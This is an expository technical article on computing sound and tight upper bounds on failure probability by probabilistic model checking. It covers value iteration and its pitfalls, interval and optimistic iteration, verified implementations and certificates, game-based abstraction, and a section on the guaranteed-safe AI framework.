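# Soundness and tightness of abstraction-based upper bounds on failure probability

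## Failure probability, world models and verifiers

An abstraction-based upper bound on failure probability is a cap on the probability that a system ever fails, computed from a simplified model of the system. The bound is sound if the true probability does not exceed it, and tight if it is close to the true probability. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because 1 is a sound upper bound on any probability, but that bound is useless. It is harder to compute a sound bound that is low enough to act on.

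The techniques come mostly from probabilistic model checking, a branch of computer science in which a program computes the probability that a precisely stated property holds in a mathematical model of a system with random behaviour. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), the earliest work dates from the 1980s and mainly aimed to show that randomised algorithms are correct. Engineers have since used the methods on airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft designs. Technical standards for such systems often specify an acceptable probability or rate of failure, and model checking gives engineers a figure to compare with it.

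### Markov chains, decision processes and strategies

The simplest model is a Markov chain. It has a set of states and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system reached it. Some of the states are failures, and $F$ is the set of those states. The failure probability is the probability that a run of the chain ever enters $F$, or that it enters $F$ within a given number of steps, called the horizon.

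Many systems can't be modelled this way because they include events to which nobody can justifiably assign a probability. A Markov decision process (MDP) can represent such events. Each state has one or more actions, and each action has its own probability distribution over next states. A step consists of a choice of action followed by a random move. The choice is nondeterministic, which in this field means that the model assigns no probabilities to the options, not that the choice is random. A Markov chain is an MDP with one action per state.

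A strategy is a rule that settles these choices, possibly by looking at everything that has happened so far. (The literature also uses "policy", "scheduler" and "adversary" for the same thing.) Once a strategy $\sigma$ is in place, only chance remains, and the failure probability from a state $s$ is a definite number $p_s^{\sigma}(F)$. Without one there is a whole range of numbers, and the two ends of the range have names, the maximum and minimum reachability probability:

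$$p_s^{\max}(F) = \sup_{\sigma} p_s^{\sigma}(F), \qquad p_s^{\min}(F) = \inf_{\sigma} p_s^{\sigma}(F).$$

For example, a machine can be running, failed or finished, and the last two states are permanent. While running, it goes either fast or slow in each cycle.

| Speed | Fails this cycle | Finishes this cycle | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Slow | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

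Suppose the machine always runs fast, and let $x$ be the probability that it eventually fails. It can fail in this cycle, or keep running and face the same probability of failure again, so $x = 0.10 + 0.50x$ and $x = 0.2$. If it always runs slow, $x = 0.05 + 0.90x$ and $x = 0.5$. Running slow halves the risk per cycle but raises the overall failure probability from 0.2 to 0.5, because the machine runs for ten cycles on average instead of two.

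There are infinitely many other strategies, such as alternating the speeds or slowing down after the fifth cycle, but their failure probabilities all lie between 0.2 and 0.5. For the probability of ever reaching a set of states, some strategy that depends only on the present state always attains the optimum, a standard result that Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010) restate in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*. So only two strategies need to be checked here. A model with a thousand states and two actions in each has $2^{1000}$ such strategies, which is too many to try.

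The way round this is to generalise the little equation for $x$. Set $x_s = 1$ for every failure state, and for every other state require

$$x_s = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, x_{s'},$$

where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$. In words, the worst failure probability from here is the worst, over the available actions, of the average failure probability from wherever the system lands next. The maximum reachability probabilities are the smallest non-negative numbers that satisfy this. ("Smallest" matters. For the finished state the equation only states that $x = x$, which any number satisfies, and the right answer is 0.) Replacing the max with a min gives the equation for the minimum.

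Value iteration solves the equation by brute repetition. Start with 1 for failure states and 0 for everything else, put these numbers into the right-hand side, take what comes out as the new numbers, and go on until they have more or less stopped changing. For the running machine this gives:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.217 | 0.245 | 0.349 | 0.498 |
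| Minimum | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.136 | 0.168 | 0.184 | 0.199 | 0.200 |

Round $n$ gives the largest (or smallest) probability of failing within $n$ cycles, so one computation covers every horizon up to the last round. The machine's most dangerous behaviour also depends on the horizon. It is running fast when one or two cycles remain and running slow when three or more remain.

The values computed by standard value iteration approach the true maximum from below, so stopping early gives a figure that is slightly too small. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, therefore class the method as strictly speaking unsound. In the worst case, the number of rounds also grows exponentially with the size of the model, whereas linear programming, a general method for optimising under linear constraints, solves the same problem in polynomial time. In practice, though,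 value iteration is often faster than general-purpose linear programming solvers on the usual verification benchmarks, as *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out. Researchers have also extended value iteration to produce a lower and an upper bound together.

### Who makes the choices

So does the machine fail with probability 0.2 or 0.5? The MDP can't settle that, because it depends on who sets the speed.

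Sometimes a choice in the model is still open to the designer. If the operator is free to set the speed and will follow advice, we compute the minimum failure probability and recommend the strategy that attains it (always run fast). Much recent work on robots uses MDPs this way to construct a controller along with a guarantee about it.

In other models, a choice represents an opponent's move or an unknown feature of the environment. Hensel and colleagues give the example of a randomised protocol in which several computers update a shared counter until they agree on an outcome. The model assigns probabilities to the coin flips but leaves open the order in which the computers reach the counter, because that order has no known probabilities. Security analysts also leave an attacker's moves open. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an early study that computed the best sequence of calls to a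 bank's programming interface for working out a customer's PIN. In both cases the number of interest is the maximum.

The maximum is needed because of what the bound claims, more than out of caution. Saying that a system fails with probability at most $p$, whatever its surroundings do, means that $p_s^{\sigma}(F) \le p$ for every strategy $\sigma$ of the surroundings, which is equivalent to $p_s^{\max}(F) \le p$. An average over strategies would give a lower number, but computing it requires the probabilities that the modeller did not have. If customers' orders determine the machine's speed, then the claim "at most 0.2" is false, even though the failure probability would stay within 0.2 for some patterns of orders.

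Most real models contain both sorts of choice. When the controller already exists, the analyst builds its strategy into the model, and the safety claim needs the maximum failure probability over all the remaining choices, none of which are the controller's. When the controller is still to be designed, the right quantity is the lowest failure probability it can guarantee in the worst environment, which is the minimum over the controller's strategies of the maximum over the environment's. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a game in which an agent picks actions and an adversary, "nature", picks the probabilities that the modeller could not determine exactly.

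*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) models a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. With a fair die and perfect play, they lose with probability 0.369. If the probability of each face can instead lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36, the probability of losing falls to 0.204 when the die favours the players and rises to 0.569 when it works against them. Of these three figures, only 0.569 is an upper bound on the probability of losing for all dice in that range.

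Even without abstraction, taking the maximum over every strategy can overstate the failure probability, because some strategies use information that the real environment does not have. In another example from Hensel and colleagues, the code-breaking game Mastermind, an opponent who may act on the full state of the model already knows the secret and wins trivially. The maximum over such opponents is exact for the MDP but too pessimistic about the game. Models that restrict what a strategy can observe avoid this problem, but verifying them exactly is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case.

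### Why large models need abstraction

Value iteration processes every state in every round, and the number of states quickly becomes unmanageable, which specialists call the state-space explosion problem. The orchard game with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away has 90 states. With four kinds, four pieces of each and a raven five steps away, it has about 22,500. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that involved models with more than $10^{10}$ states. Each new component multiplies the count, so thirty parts that can each be working or broken give over a billion combinations. A quantity that varies continuously, such as a position or a temperature, gives infinitely many states.

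Abstraction is the standard response. The analyst groups the states of the full model, called the concrete model, and builds a smaller model with one state per group. This removes details that have little bearing on failure, and the smaller model may still be accurate enough to be informative.

But grouping loses information, and this adds choices to the small model. For example, suppose a different machine is modelled as a plain Markov chain, with no choices. In each cycle, a new machine either finishes its job or becomes worn, with probability 0.5 each. A worn machine fails with probability 0.2, and otherwise a technician makes it as good as new. The failure probability starting from new is $1/6$, or about 0.17.

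Now we merge "new" and "worn" into one group, "running". If the machine is new, it finishes with probability 0.5 and stays in the group with probability 0.5. If it is worn, it fails with probability 0.2 and stays in the group with probability 0.8. The abstraction no longer records whether the machine is new or worn, and the analyst has no basis for assigning a probability to each. The only safe option is to model the two moves as a nondeterministic choice. This turns a chain with no choices into an MDP.

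Every run of the real machine is also a run of this MDP, one in which the choices alternate properly. The MDP's maximum failure probability is therefore a sound upper bound on the machine's, and its minimum is a sound lower bound. But the MDP also contains runs that the machine could never produce. A strategy can choose the worn move every time, as if servicing had no effect, and then failure is eventually certain. Another strategy can choose the new move every time, and then failure never occurs. The bounds are therefore 0 and 1, while the true value is 0.17. They are sound but vacuous, because they don't exclude any possible probability.

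Behaviour that the abstraction allows but the concrete model does not is spurious. If the concrete model is itself an MDP, abstraction adds new choices to the existing ones. The existing choices belong to a controller or an environment, while the new ones represent only the information the analyst discarded. Kattenbelt and colleagues built their method on keeping the two kinds of choice separate.

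### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

The most ambitious proposed use of such bounds is to certify advanced AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In one of their examples, the system screens orders for synthetic DNA, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the verifier must show that the risk of harmful use of a given sequence is below a conservative limit. Formally, their world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions, whereas an ordinary MDP returns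 only one. The choice among these distributions is nondeterministic, and the AI system doesn't make it. They suggest modelling human behaviour this way, by listing things that people might do without assigning probabilities and having the verifier check the specification against all of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10. Ad hoc testing is Level 1. The middle levels include automated searches for inputs that make the system misbehave, and Level 6 methods would cover every possible input if they ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much of the input space a search has covered after a finite time. A Level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model. With the AI system's own strategy built into the model, this bound is at or above the maximum failure probability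 over everything else the model leaves open. Whoever decides on deployment can then compare the bound with a risk threshold, the largest failure probability they will accept. It is disputed whether anyone can build adequate world models for open-ended settings.

Every bound of this kind holds relative to its world model, however good the verifier is. The figure of 0.5 for the first machine is proved from a table of six numbers. If the real machine, when run slow, fails with probability 0.06 per cycle and finishes with probability 0.04, its true maximum failure probability is 0.6, even though the proof is valid for the table. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over $n$ steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least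 $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 1000$, this lower bound is about 0.37, so even a system proved never to fail in the model could fail in reality with probability up to about 0.63.

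## What makes an upper bound sound, tight or useful

Let $p$ be the failure probability of interest in a given world model, which may itself be inaccurate. For a safety claim, $p$ is the maximum over all choices the environment controls. A verifier that can't compute $p$ exactly may still output a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$. These bounds may be correct but too far apart to be useful, and a small gap between them doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

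### Soundness, gaps and vacuity

The upper bound is sound if $p \le U$, and the lower bound is sound if $L \le p$. A verifier is sound if every bound it outputs, for every model it accepts, is sound. This is a stricter condition, because a single bound can be sound by luck. For example, a program that prints 0.6 for every input gives a sound upper bound for the machine in the running example above, whose maximum failure probability is 0.5, but an unsound one for a machine that fails with probability 0.7.

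If two sound verifiers analyse the same model, the smaller of their upper bounds is still sound, and so is the larger of their lower bounds. If one verifier's lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound, at least one of the verifiers contains an error.

An upper bound $U$ is tighter when its slack, $U - p$, is smaller, where $p$ is the true failure probability. The slack cannot be computed without knowing $p$, but the gap $U - L$ can be computed from the upper and lower bounds alone. Because $L \le p$, the gap is at least as large as the slack. Kattenbelt and colleagues use the bounds this way to measure quantitatively how good an abstraction is.

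Whether a given gap is small depends on the size of $p$. The relative gap, $(U-L)/L$, takes this into account.

| True value | $L$ | $U$ | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.295 | 0.305 | 0.01 | 3.4% |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no finite value |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000009 | 0.0000011 | 0.0000002 | 22% |

An absolute gap of 0.01 is small in the first row but too large to be useful in the second, where the upper bound is ten thousand times the true value. The relative gap is a better measure for rare failures, but it is harder to shrink because the verifier needs a lower bound above zero. To get one, it has to prove that failure can happen and about how often.

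An upper bound of 1 or a lower bound of 0 on a probability is vacuous because it excludes nothing. A bound that excludes most values can still be useless if it does not answer the question being asked. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical question for a model checker, which is whether the probability that the queue of a router on a chip overflows within a certain number of clock cycles is below $10^{-5}$. An upper bound of 0.01 rules out 99% of the range from 0 to 1 but does not answer that question.

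### From bounds to a decision

Let $\tau$ be the risk threshold, and suppose both bounds are sound.

| Position of the bounds | What follows |
|---|---|
| $U \le \tau$ | The system is acceptable, since $p \le \tau$ |
| $L > \tau$ | The system is unacceptable, since $p > \tau$ |
| $L \le \tau < U$ | Nothing |

In the last case the verifier can try again with a more precise abstraction. Kattenbelt and colleagues also use the bounds to decide how to refine the abstraction.

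Any gap smaller than the distance between $p$ and $\tau$ is enough to decide whether the system is acceptable. If $p$ is below $\tau$, then $U$ is at most $p$ plus the gap, which is still below $\tau$. The same argument works for $L$ when $p$ is above $\tau$. Tightness therefore matters most for borderline systems. With a threshold of 0.1 and a true value of 0.02, any gap under 0.08 is enough, so the upper bound can be almost five times the true value. With a true value of 0.099, the gap may have to be below 0.001. If $p$ equals $\tau$, the system is acceptable, but a method whose upper bound only approaches $p$ from above will never certify it.

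Certification uses only $U$. Rejection needs $L$, which must be a lower bound on the right quantity. In the running example, the minimum is 0.2 and the maximum is 0.5, so even an exact lower bound on the minimum is a loose lower bound on the maximum. Kattenbelt and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the minimum is known to be close to 0 and the maximum close to 1. A method that gives one pair of bounds for both can at best report about 0 and 1. The abstraction then looks uninformative, even though it may have determined both quantities almost exactly.

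### Why an upper bound may be high

Suppose a verifier reports $U = 0.4$ and the threshold is 0.1. The system may really fail with probability 0.4, or it may fail with probability 0.001 and the analysis is crude. The upper bound alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. A lower bound of 0.39 would show that the model's failure probability is between 0.39 and 0.4. A lower bound of 0 would not show that the system is safe, because a crude analysis of a dangerous system also gives a low $L$.

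Abstraction is the one source of slack that a verifier can remove by itself. In the example of the machine with the technician, merging "new" and "worn" raised the upper bound from 1/6 to 1 without changing the machine, and splitting them again brings the bound back to 1/6.

Imprecision in the world model also raises the bound, but refinement can't lower it, because the worst case is already exact for the model as written. In the orchard game, the uncertain die raises the worst-case probability of losing from 0.369 to 0.569, and an analyst can lower that figure only by learning more about the die. Such imprecision is common because, as Hensel and colleagues point out, transition probabilities are often approximated from data. An opponent who can see more in the model than in reality, like the Mastermind player who knows the secret, similarly raises the bound.

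The remaining possibility is that the system is dangerous, and then somebody has to change the system.

One bound can contain a bit of each. Say an abstraction of the orchard game with the uncertain die gives $U = 0.65$. That figure is the sum of 0.369 for the fair-die game, 0.200 for not knowing the die, and 0.081 of slack. What would help depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | What could bring the upper bound down to it |
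|---|---|
| 0.6 | Refining the abstraction, since the exact worst case is 0.569 |
| 0.5 | Refining it and also measuring the die more precisely |
| 0.2 | Only a change to the game, since players lose with probability 0.204 even with the most favourable die |

If $U$ is above the threshold and the gap is wide, the next step is to refine the abstraction. If the gap is narrow, the cause is the model or the system. To tell which, the analyst can recompute the failure probability with the uncertain quantities at their most favourable values. If the result is still above the threshold, better measurements of those quantities won't bring the failure probability below it.

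We can also work out how precise the measurements need to be. Storm, the model checker that Hensel and colleagues built, can treat an unknown probability as a symbol and divide its possible values into those that meet a requirement and those that violate it. For example, suppose that running the machine slow makes it fail with probability $q$ and finish with probability $0.1 - q$ in each cycle, where $q$ lies between 0.04 and 0.06. Always running slow then gives the maximum failure probability, $10q$. With a threshold of 0.55, the machine is acceptable exactly when $q \le 0.055$, so the measurements have to establish this bound. The analysis becomes harder for models with many unknowns. The formula for the failure probability can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns, and even deciding whether any values satisfy a requirement is as hard as finding a root of a polynomial in several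 variables.

### How a computed bound can be unsound

All of this assumes that the computer outputs the number the theory defines, which standard value iteration doesn't guarantee for a failure probability with no fixed horizon.

Consider a system that in each step fails with probability $10^{-7}$, becomes permanently safe with probability $10^{-7}$, and otherwise stays as it is. Failure and safety are equally likely, so the true failure probability is 0.5. Value iteration starts from 0, and after $n$ rounds it has reached

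$$x_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - (1 - 2\cdot 10^{-7})^n\right).$$

This converges to 0.5, but the program has to stop at some point. A common rule is to stop when no value has changed by more than a fixed tolerance, typically $10^{-6}$, in the last round. The first round raises the value from 0 to $10^{-7}$. This change is below the tolerance, so the program stops and reports a failure probability of $10^{-7}$.

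The other common rule divides the change by the new value. With this rule, the program no longer stops at once, but it still stops after about 912,000 rounds, when the value is 0.083. Under either rule, a system that fails half the time would pass a threshold of 0.1.

Both rules measure how much the value changes per iteration, but the error depends on how far the value still is from its limit. In this system, that distance is always about five million times the last change. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) stress in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that the tolerance has in general no formal relation to the error in the result.

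The example is artificial, but mature tools fail on less extreme ones. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran two widely used model checkers, PRISM and Storm, on a five-state model with a true maximum of 0.75. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, both returned 0.7248. Tightening the tolerance to $10^{-8}$ gave 0.7497, but nothing in the output showed how close this was to the true value. Researchers first noticed the problem on hand-made models and later found it in benchmarks and real case studies. Value iteration does come within the requested tolerance on most case studies, but it doesn't guarantee that it has.

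The abstraction's exact maximum failure probability is a sound upper bound, but value iteration approaches it from below, so the reported number may be too low to be an upper bound. If the abstraction overestimates the true probability by more than this shortfall, the reported number is still an upper bound, but nobody has proved that it is.

When a question has a fixed horizon, the horizon sets the number of rounds, so there is no need to decide when to stop, and the only remaining errors come from rounding. For 1,000 steps, the answer here is about 0.0001.

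### Iterating from above as well

Interval iteration, which Haddad and Monmege proposed, runs value iteration twice in parallel. The first run starts from 0 as usual. The second starts from 1 for every state whose outcome is still open. It works because the one-step equation preserves order: if upper bounds go into the right-hand side, upper bounds come out. The bounds are therefore sound after every round, however early the program stops. For the slow system they develop like this:

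| Rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.9999999 |
| 912,000 | 0.083 | 0.917 |
| 5 million | 0.316 | 0.684 |
| 20 million | 0.491 | 0.509 |
| 69.1 million | 0.4999995 | 0.5000005 |

At the point where standard value iteration stopped and reported 0.083, interval iteration still has an upper bound of 0.917, so it clearly needs to continue. A decision may not require iterating as far as the last row. About 4.6 million rounds are enough to certify the system against a threshold of 0.7, or to reject it against a threshold of 0.3.

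Kohlen and colleagues prove a general limit on how long convergence can take. Let $\eta$ be the smallest transition probability in the model, and let $I$ be a number of steps within which every strategy has at least probability $\eta^I$ of reaching a permanent outcome. Then after $nI$ rounds the gap is at most $(1-\eta^I)^n$. For the slow system, $\eta = 10^{-7}$ and $I = 1$, so the gap must fall to $10^{-6}$ within 138 million rounds, twice as many as it actually needed. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $I = 10$, the limit for the same gap is more than $10^{12}$ rounds. Most real models converge far sooner. Quatmann and Katoen's small model with the true value of 0.75 took about 300,000 rounds.

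The run from above can get stuck. Suppose the environment in the slow system may also choose to wait, which leaves the state unchanged. Waiting forever never leads to failure, so the true maximum is still 0.5. But waiting adds the option $x = x$ to the equation, so an upper bound that starts at 1 stays at 1 in every round, which is sound but vacuous.

The general form of this problem is an end component, a group of states in which some strategy can keep the system forever. For maximum probabilities, the program must first find all end components and collapse each into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out. For minimum probabilities, it can simply set the value to 0 in an end component that contains no failure state, because the minimising strategy can stay there. Collapsing preserves the answer but takes time and memory. In experiments by Hartmanns and Kaminski, it took negligible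 time for some models and caused a timeout for others.

Sound value iteration, Quatmann and Katoen's method, gets its bounds from a different calculation. For each undecided state $s$ of a Markov chain, let $f_k(s)$ be the probability of failing within $k$ steps and $r_k(s)$ the probability of still being undecided after $k$ steps. Let $u$ be the largest true failure probability among the undecided states, and $m$ a state that attains it. From $m$, the system either fails within $k$ steps or is still undecided, and in the latter case its chance of failing later is at most $u$. So $u \le f_k(m) + r_k(m)\,u$, which rearranges to $u \le f_k(m)/(1-r_k(m))$. Nobody knows which state $m$ is, but taking the largest such ratio over all undecided states is safe, and this gives

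$$p(s) \;\le\; f_k(s) + r_k(s)\,\max_{t}\frac{f_k(t)}{1-r_k(t)}.$$

Replacing the max with a min gives the lower bound. For the slow system with $k=1$, the ratio is $10^{-7}/(2\cdot 10^{-7}) = 0.5$, and both bounds equal 0.5 after a single round. They meet this quickly because there is only one undecided state. With many states, the ratios differ and the bounds converge gradually. Quatmann and Katoen extend the method to MDPs and report that it was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average. The extended method still requires end components to be collapsed.

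Optimistic value iteration takes advantage of ordinary value iteration usually being right. It runs value iteration from below until the usual stopping rule applies, then guesses an upper bound by adding the tolerance to every value. It tests the guess by applying the one-step equation once. If no value rises, the guess is a true upper bound. Each round preserves order, so further rounds starting from the guess never raise its values. Zero lies below the guess in every state, so the values that start from zero never exceed the guess either. Those values converge to the true probabilities, which therefore can't exceed the guess.

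If the test fails, the program continues from below with a smaller tolerance and guesses again. In the slow system, every guess under 0.5 rises and fails the test. The basic method therefore gives no false answer there, but it saves little work because it needs about 66 million rounds before a guess can succeed.

Hartmanns and Kaminski tested the method on 94 benchmark problems, half about probabilities and half about expected costs or rewards. In most cases it took less than 50% longer than plain value iteration, and where they had reference results, all its answers were correct. For failure probabilities, it also doesn't require collapsing end components. However, their version might never stop, because it could keep making guesses that it can't prove. They saw this happen only in constructed examples.

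Two-sided methods also exist for richer models. *Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2022) adapts the guess-and-prove approach to two-player games, which a verifier must solve when its abstraction is a game. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tracks lower and upper values for MDPs whose transition probabilities lie in intervals. For ordinary MDPs, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues compared the main algorithms on three benchmark sets in *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (2026). They recommend value iteration, including the optimistic kind, as a sensible default, though other methods are better in particular settings.

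### Rounding in a safe direction

So far we have assumed exact arithmetic, but computers round. Standard double-precision numbers can't represent 1/10 exactly, and Hensel and colleagues put the error at $5\cdot10^{-18}$. A single error of this size is harmless, but in the slow system errors accumulate until the outcome is decided, so an error of $5\cdot10^{-17}$ in every round can build up to about $2.5\cdot10^{-10}$. Rounding can also change the structure of a model. If the system stays in a state with probability $1-10^{-17}$, the computer stores that probability as exactly 1.

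One remedy is to use exact fractions. These grow very long under value iteration, so tools combine them with other algorithms. Policy iteration, for instance, computes the exact value of one strategy, improves the strategy wherever it can, and repeats until no improvement is possible. This yields the exact answer but limits the size of the models that tools can handle.

Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, keeps fast floating-point arithmetic but controls the direction of rounding. Modern processors let a program choose whether to round results up or down. If every operation on the lower bound rounds down and every operation on the upper bound rounds up, rounding can only widen the gap between them, so the bounds stay sound without any estimate of the total rounding error. But this widening may slow or prevent convergence, because rounding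 can eventually widen the gap as much as each iteration narrows it.

### Verified programs and certificates

A correct algorithm can still be implemented incorrectly. Kohlen and colleagues mention that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration contains an omission that shows up on only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection. They also found that one tool's implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards diverges on some inputs.

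Kohlen and colleagues proved an implementation correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program in which users write mathematical proofs and a small trusted core checks each inference. The proof runs from the definition of an MDP down to low-level code with directed rounding, ready for a compiler. The final theorem states that, for every state of a well-formed model, the two computed numbers enclose the true probability. These bounds are valid after any number of rounds, so the theorem holds no matter when the program stops, but for the same reason it doesn't guarantee that the bounds ever get close to each other. Kohlen and colleagues proved that they do with real numbers, but with rounding they could only test it.

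On 49 benchmark problems with between a million and a hundred million states, the program always reached a gap of $10^{-6}$. It was about as fast as unverified versions and used on average 20% more memory than one of them. The guarantee doesn't yet cover the code that collapses end components, the parser, or the conversion of the model's probabilities to floating-point numbers.

Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, take the opposite route and check the answer rather than the program. A certificate for an upper bound is just a list with one number per state. To check it, put the list through the one-step equation in exact arithmetic and confirm that no number rises, which is the same test that optimistic value iteration uses. For the undecided state of the slow system, with 1 for failure and 0 for safety, the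 results are:

| Claimed upper bound | After one exact round | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.59999998 | valid |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | valid |
| 0.083 | 0.0830000834 | not proved |

The check takes one round, even if finding the number took millions. It doesn't depend on how the number was found, so a third party can run it without trusting the original tool.

A lower bound needs more than the reversed test, in which no number may fall, because a list of all 1s always passes it. For example, the safe state only ever leads to itself, so a claim that it fails with probability 1 passes every round. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add to the certificate a second list, which bounds the number of steps from each state to failure. A state with a positive lower bound must have a finite distance. The safe state has no path to failure, so its lower bound must be 0.

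With fast arithmetic, ordinary interval iteration produced many candidate certificates that failed the exact check because rounding had moved some number in the wrong direction. A bound that fails the check may still be true, but it remains unproved. Safe rounding and smoothing both helped. Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of the old value and the result of the one-step equation. Between them, exact policy iteration and a version of interval iteration with both fixes solved and certified 396 of 447 problems.

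Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as plain model checking with policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long with interval iteration. It usually finished within a minute for models with up to 100,000 states and usually timed out above ten million. Chatterjee and colleagues also proved their certificate checker correct in Isabelle/HOL, and it normally handles a million states within 30 seconds. The earlier step, in which Storm turns the analyst's description of a system into the MDP that the certificate is about, remains unverified.

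## Game abstractions that separate two kinds of choice

Grouping the states of an MDP adds new choices to the ones it already has, and the simplest abstraction doesn't distinguish between the two. It gives each abstract state every action of every concrete state inside it, which produces an ordinary MDP that we'll call the merged model. The merged model's minimum and maximum failure probabilities are sound bounds, but the same two numbers bound both the minimum and the maximum of the concrete model. Hensel and colleagues describe these bounds as very loose.

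*Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2006) proposes assigning the two kinds of choice to two players. The resulting abstraction is a stochastic game that gives lower and upper bounds on both the minimum and the maximum failure probability. In 2010, Kattenbelt and colleagues extended the method with procedures that split abstract states automatically.

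### The rules of the game

The analyst first divides the concrete states into groups, which are the abstract states. The failure states form a group of their own, so that reaching failure means the same thing in both models. Each round of the game then has three steps:

1. Player 1 picks a concrete state from the current group.
2. Player 2 picks one of the actions available in that concrete state.
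3. Chance moves the game to a new group, with the probabilities that belong to the action.

The probability of moving to a group $B'$ is the sum of the probabilities of moving to the states in it:

$$P(s,a,B') = \sum_{s' \in B'} P(s,a,s').$$

After the random move, the game records only which group the new state is in. Player 1 can then pick any state in that group, including one the real system could not have reached. All the spurious behaviour in the game comes from this freedom. If player 1 always picked the system's actual state, the game would behave exactly like the concrete model.

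The game can be smaller than the concrete model because, once the probabilities refer to groups of states, many concrete states have exactly the same options, and the game needs only one copy of each set of options. In a seven-state example from Kattenbelt and colleagues, two of the three states in one group become identical. In a large model, thousands of states may become identical.

For example, suppose one group contains two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Each state has two actions, and after each action the system either fails or stops safely.

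| Concrete state | Failure probability, first action | Failure probability, second action |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| $s_2$ | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The system is in $s_1$, where the true minimum failure probability is 0.1 and the true maximum is 0.2. The abstraction doesn't distinguish $s_1$ from $s_2$, so its bounds have to hold for both. The merged model has four options, with failure probabilities from 0.1 to 0.6, so the minimum and the maximum are each bounded below by 0.1 and above by 0.6.

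In the game, player 1 picks a state, and player 2 then picks one of that state's two actions. If player 2 tries to avoid failure, the failure probability is 0.1 when player 1 picks $s_1$ and 0.3 when player 1 picks $s_2$, so the minimum failure probability lies between 0.1 and 0.3. If player 2 tries to cause failure, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, so the maximum lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

### Four bounds and why they are sound

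Player 2's goal determines whether the game bounds the minimum or the maximum, and player 1's goal determines whether the result is a lower or an upper bound. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the players' strategies for the whole game, and let $p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}$ be the resulting failure probability from a given group. The four combinations are:

| Bound | Player 1 | Player 2 | Value | In the example |
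|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the minimum | minimises | minimises | $\inf_{\sigma_1,\sigma_2} p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}$ | 0.1 |
| Upper bound on the minimum | maximises | minimises | $\sup_{\sigma_1}\inf_{\sigma_2} p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}$ | 0.3 |
| Lower bound on the maximum | minimises | maximises | $\sup_{\sigma_2}\inf_{\sigma_1} p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}$ | 0.2 |
| Upper bound on the maximum | maximises | maximises | $\sup_{\sigma_1,\sigma_2} p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}$ | 0.6 |

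For whole-game strategies, the order of the sup and the inf makes no difference to the value. The order of moves within a round does matter. Player 2 always knows which state player 1 has picked, so the one-step equation for the lower bound on the maximum is

$$x_B = \min_{s \in B}\, \max_{a}\, \sum_{B'} P(s,a,B')\, x_{B'}.$$

The other three equations differ only in where they have a min and where a max, and value iteration works for all of them. When both players have the same goal, they act as a single player and the game reduces to the merged model, so only the two bounds with opposing goals need a method for solving games. *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011) presents the four calculations as games on the same board with different winning rules. For the upper bound on the maximum, for instance, both players win if the play reaches the target and lose otherwise.

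The central theorem states that, for every state $s$ in a group,

$$\inf_{\sigma_1,\sigma_2} p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2} \le p_s^{\min}(F) \le \sup_{\sigma_1}\inf_{\sigma_2} p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2},$$

$$\sup_{\sigma_2}\inf_{\sigma_1} p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2} \le p_s^{\max}(F) \le \sup_{\sigma_1,\sigma_2} p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}.$$

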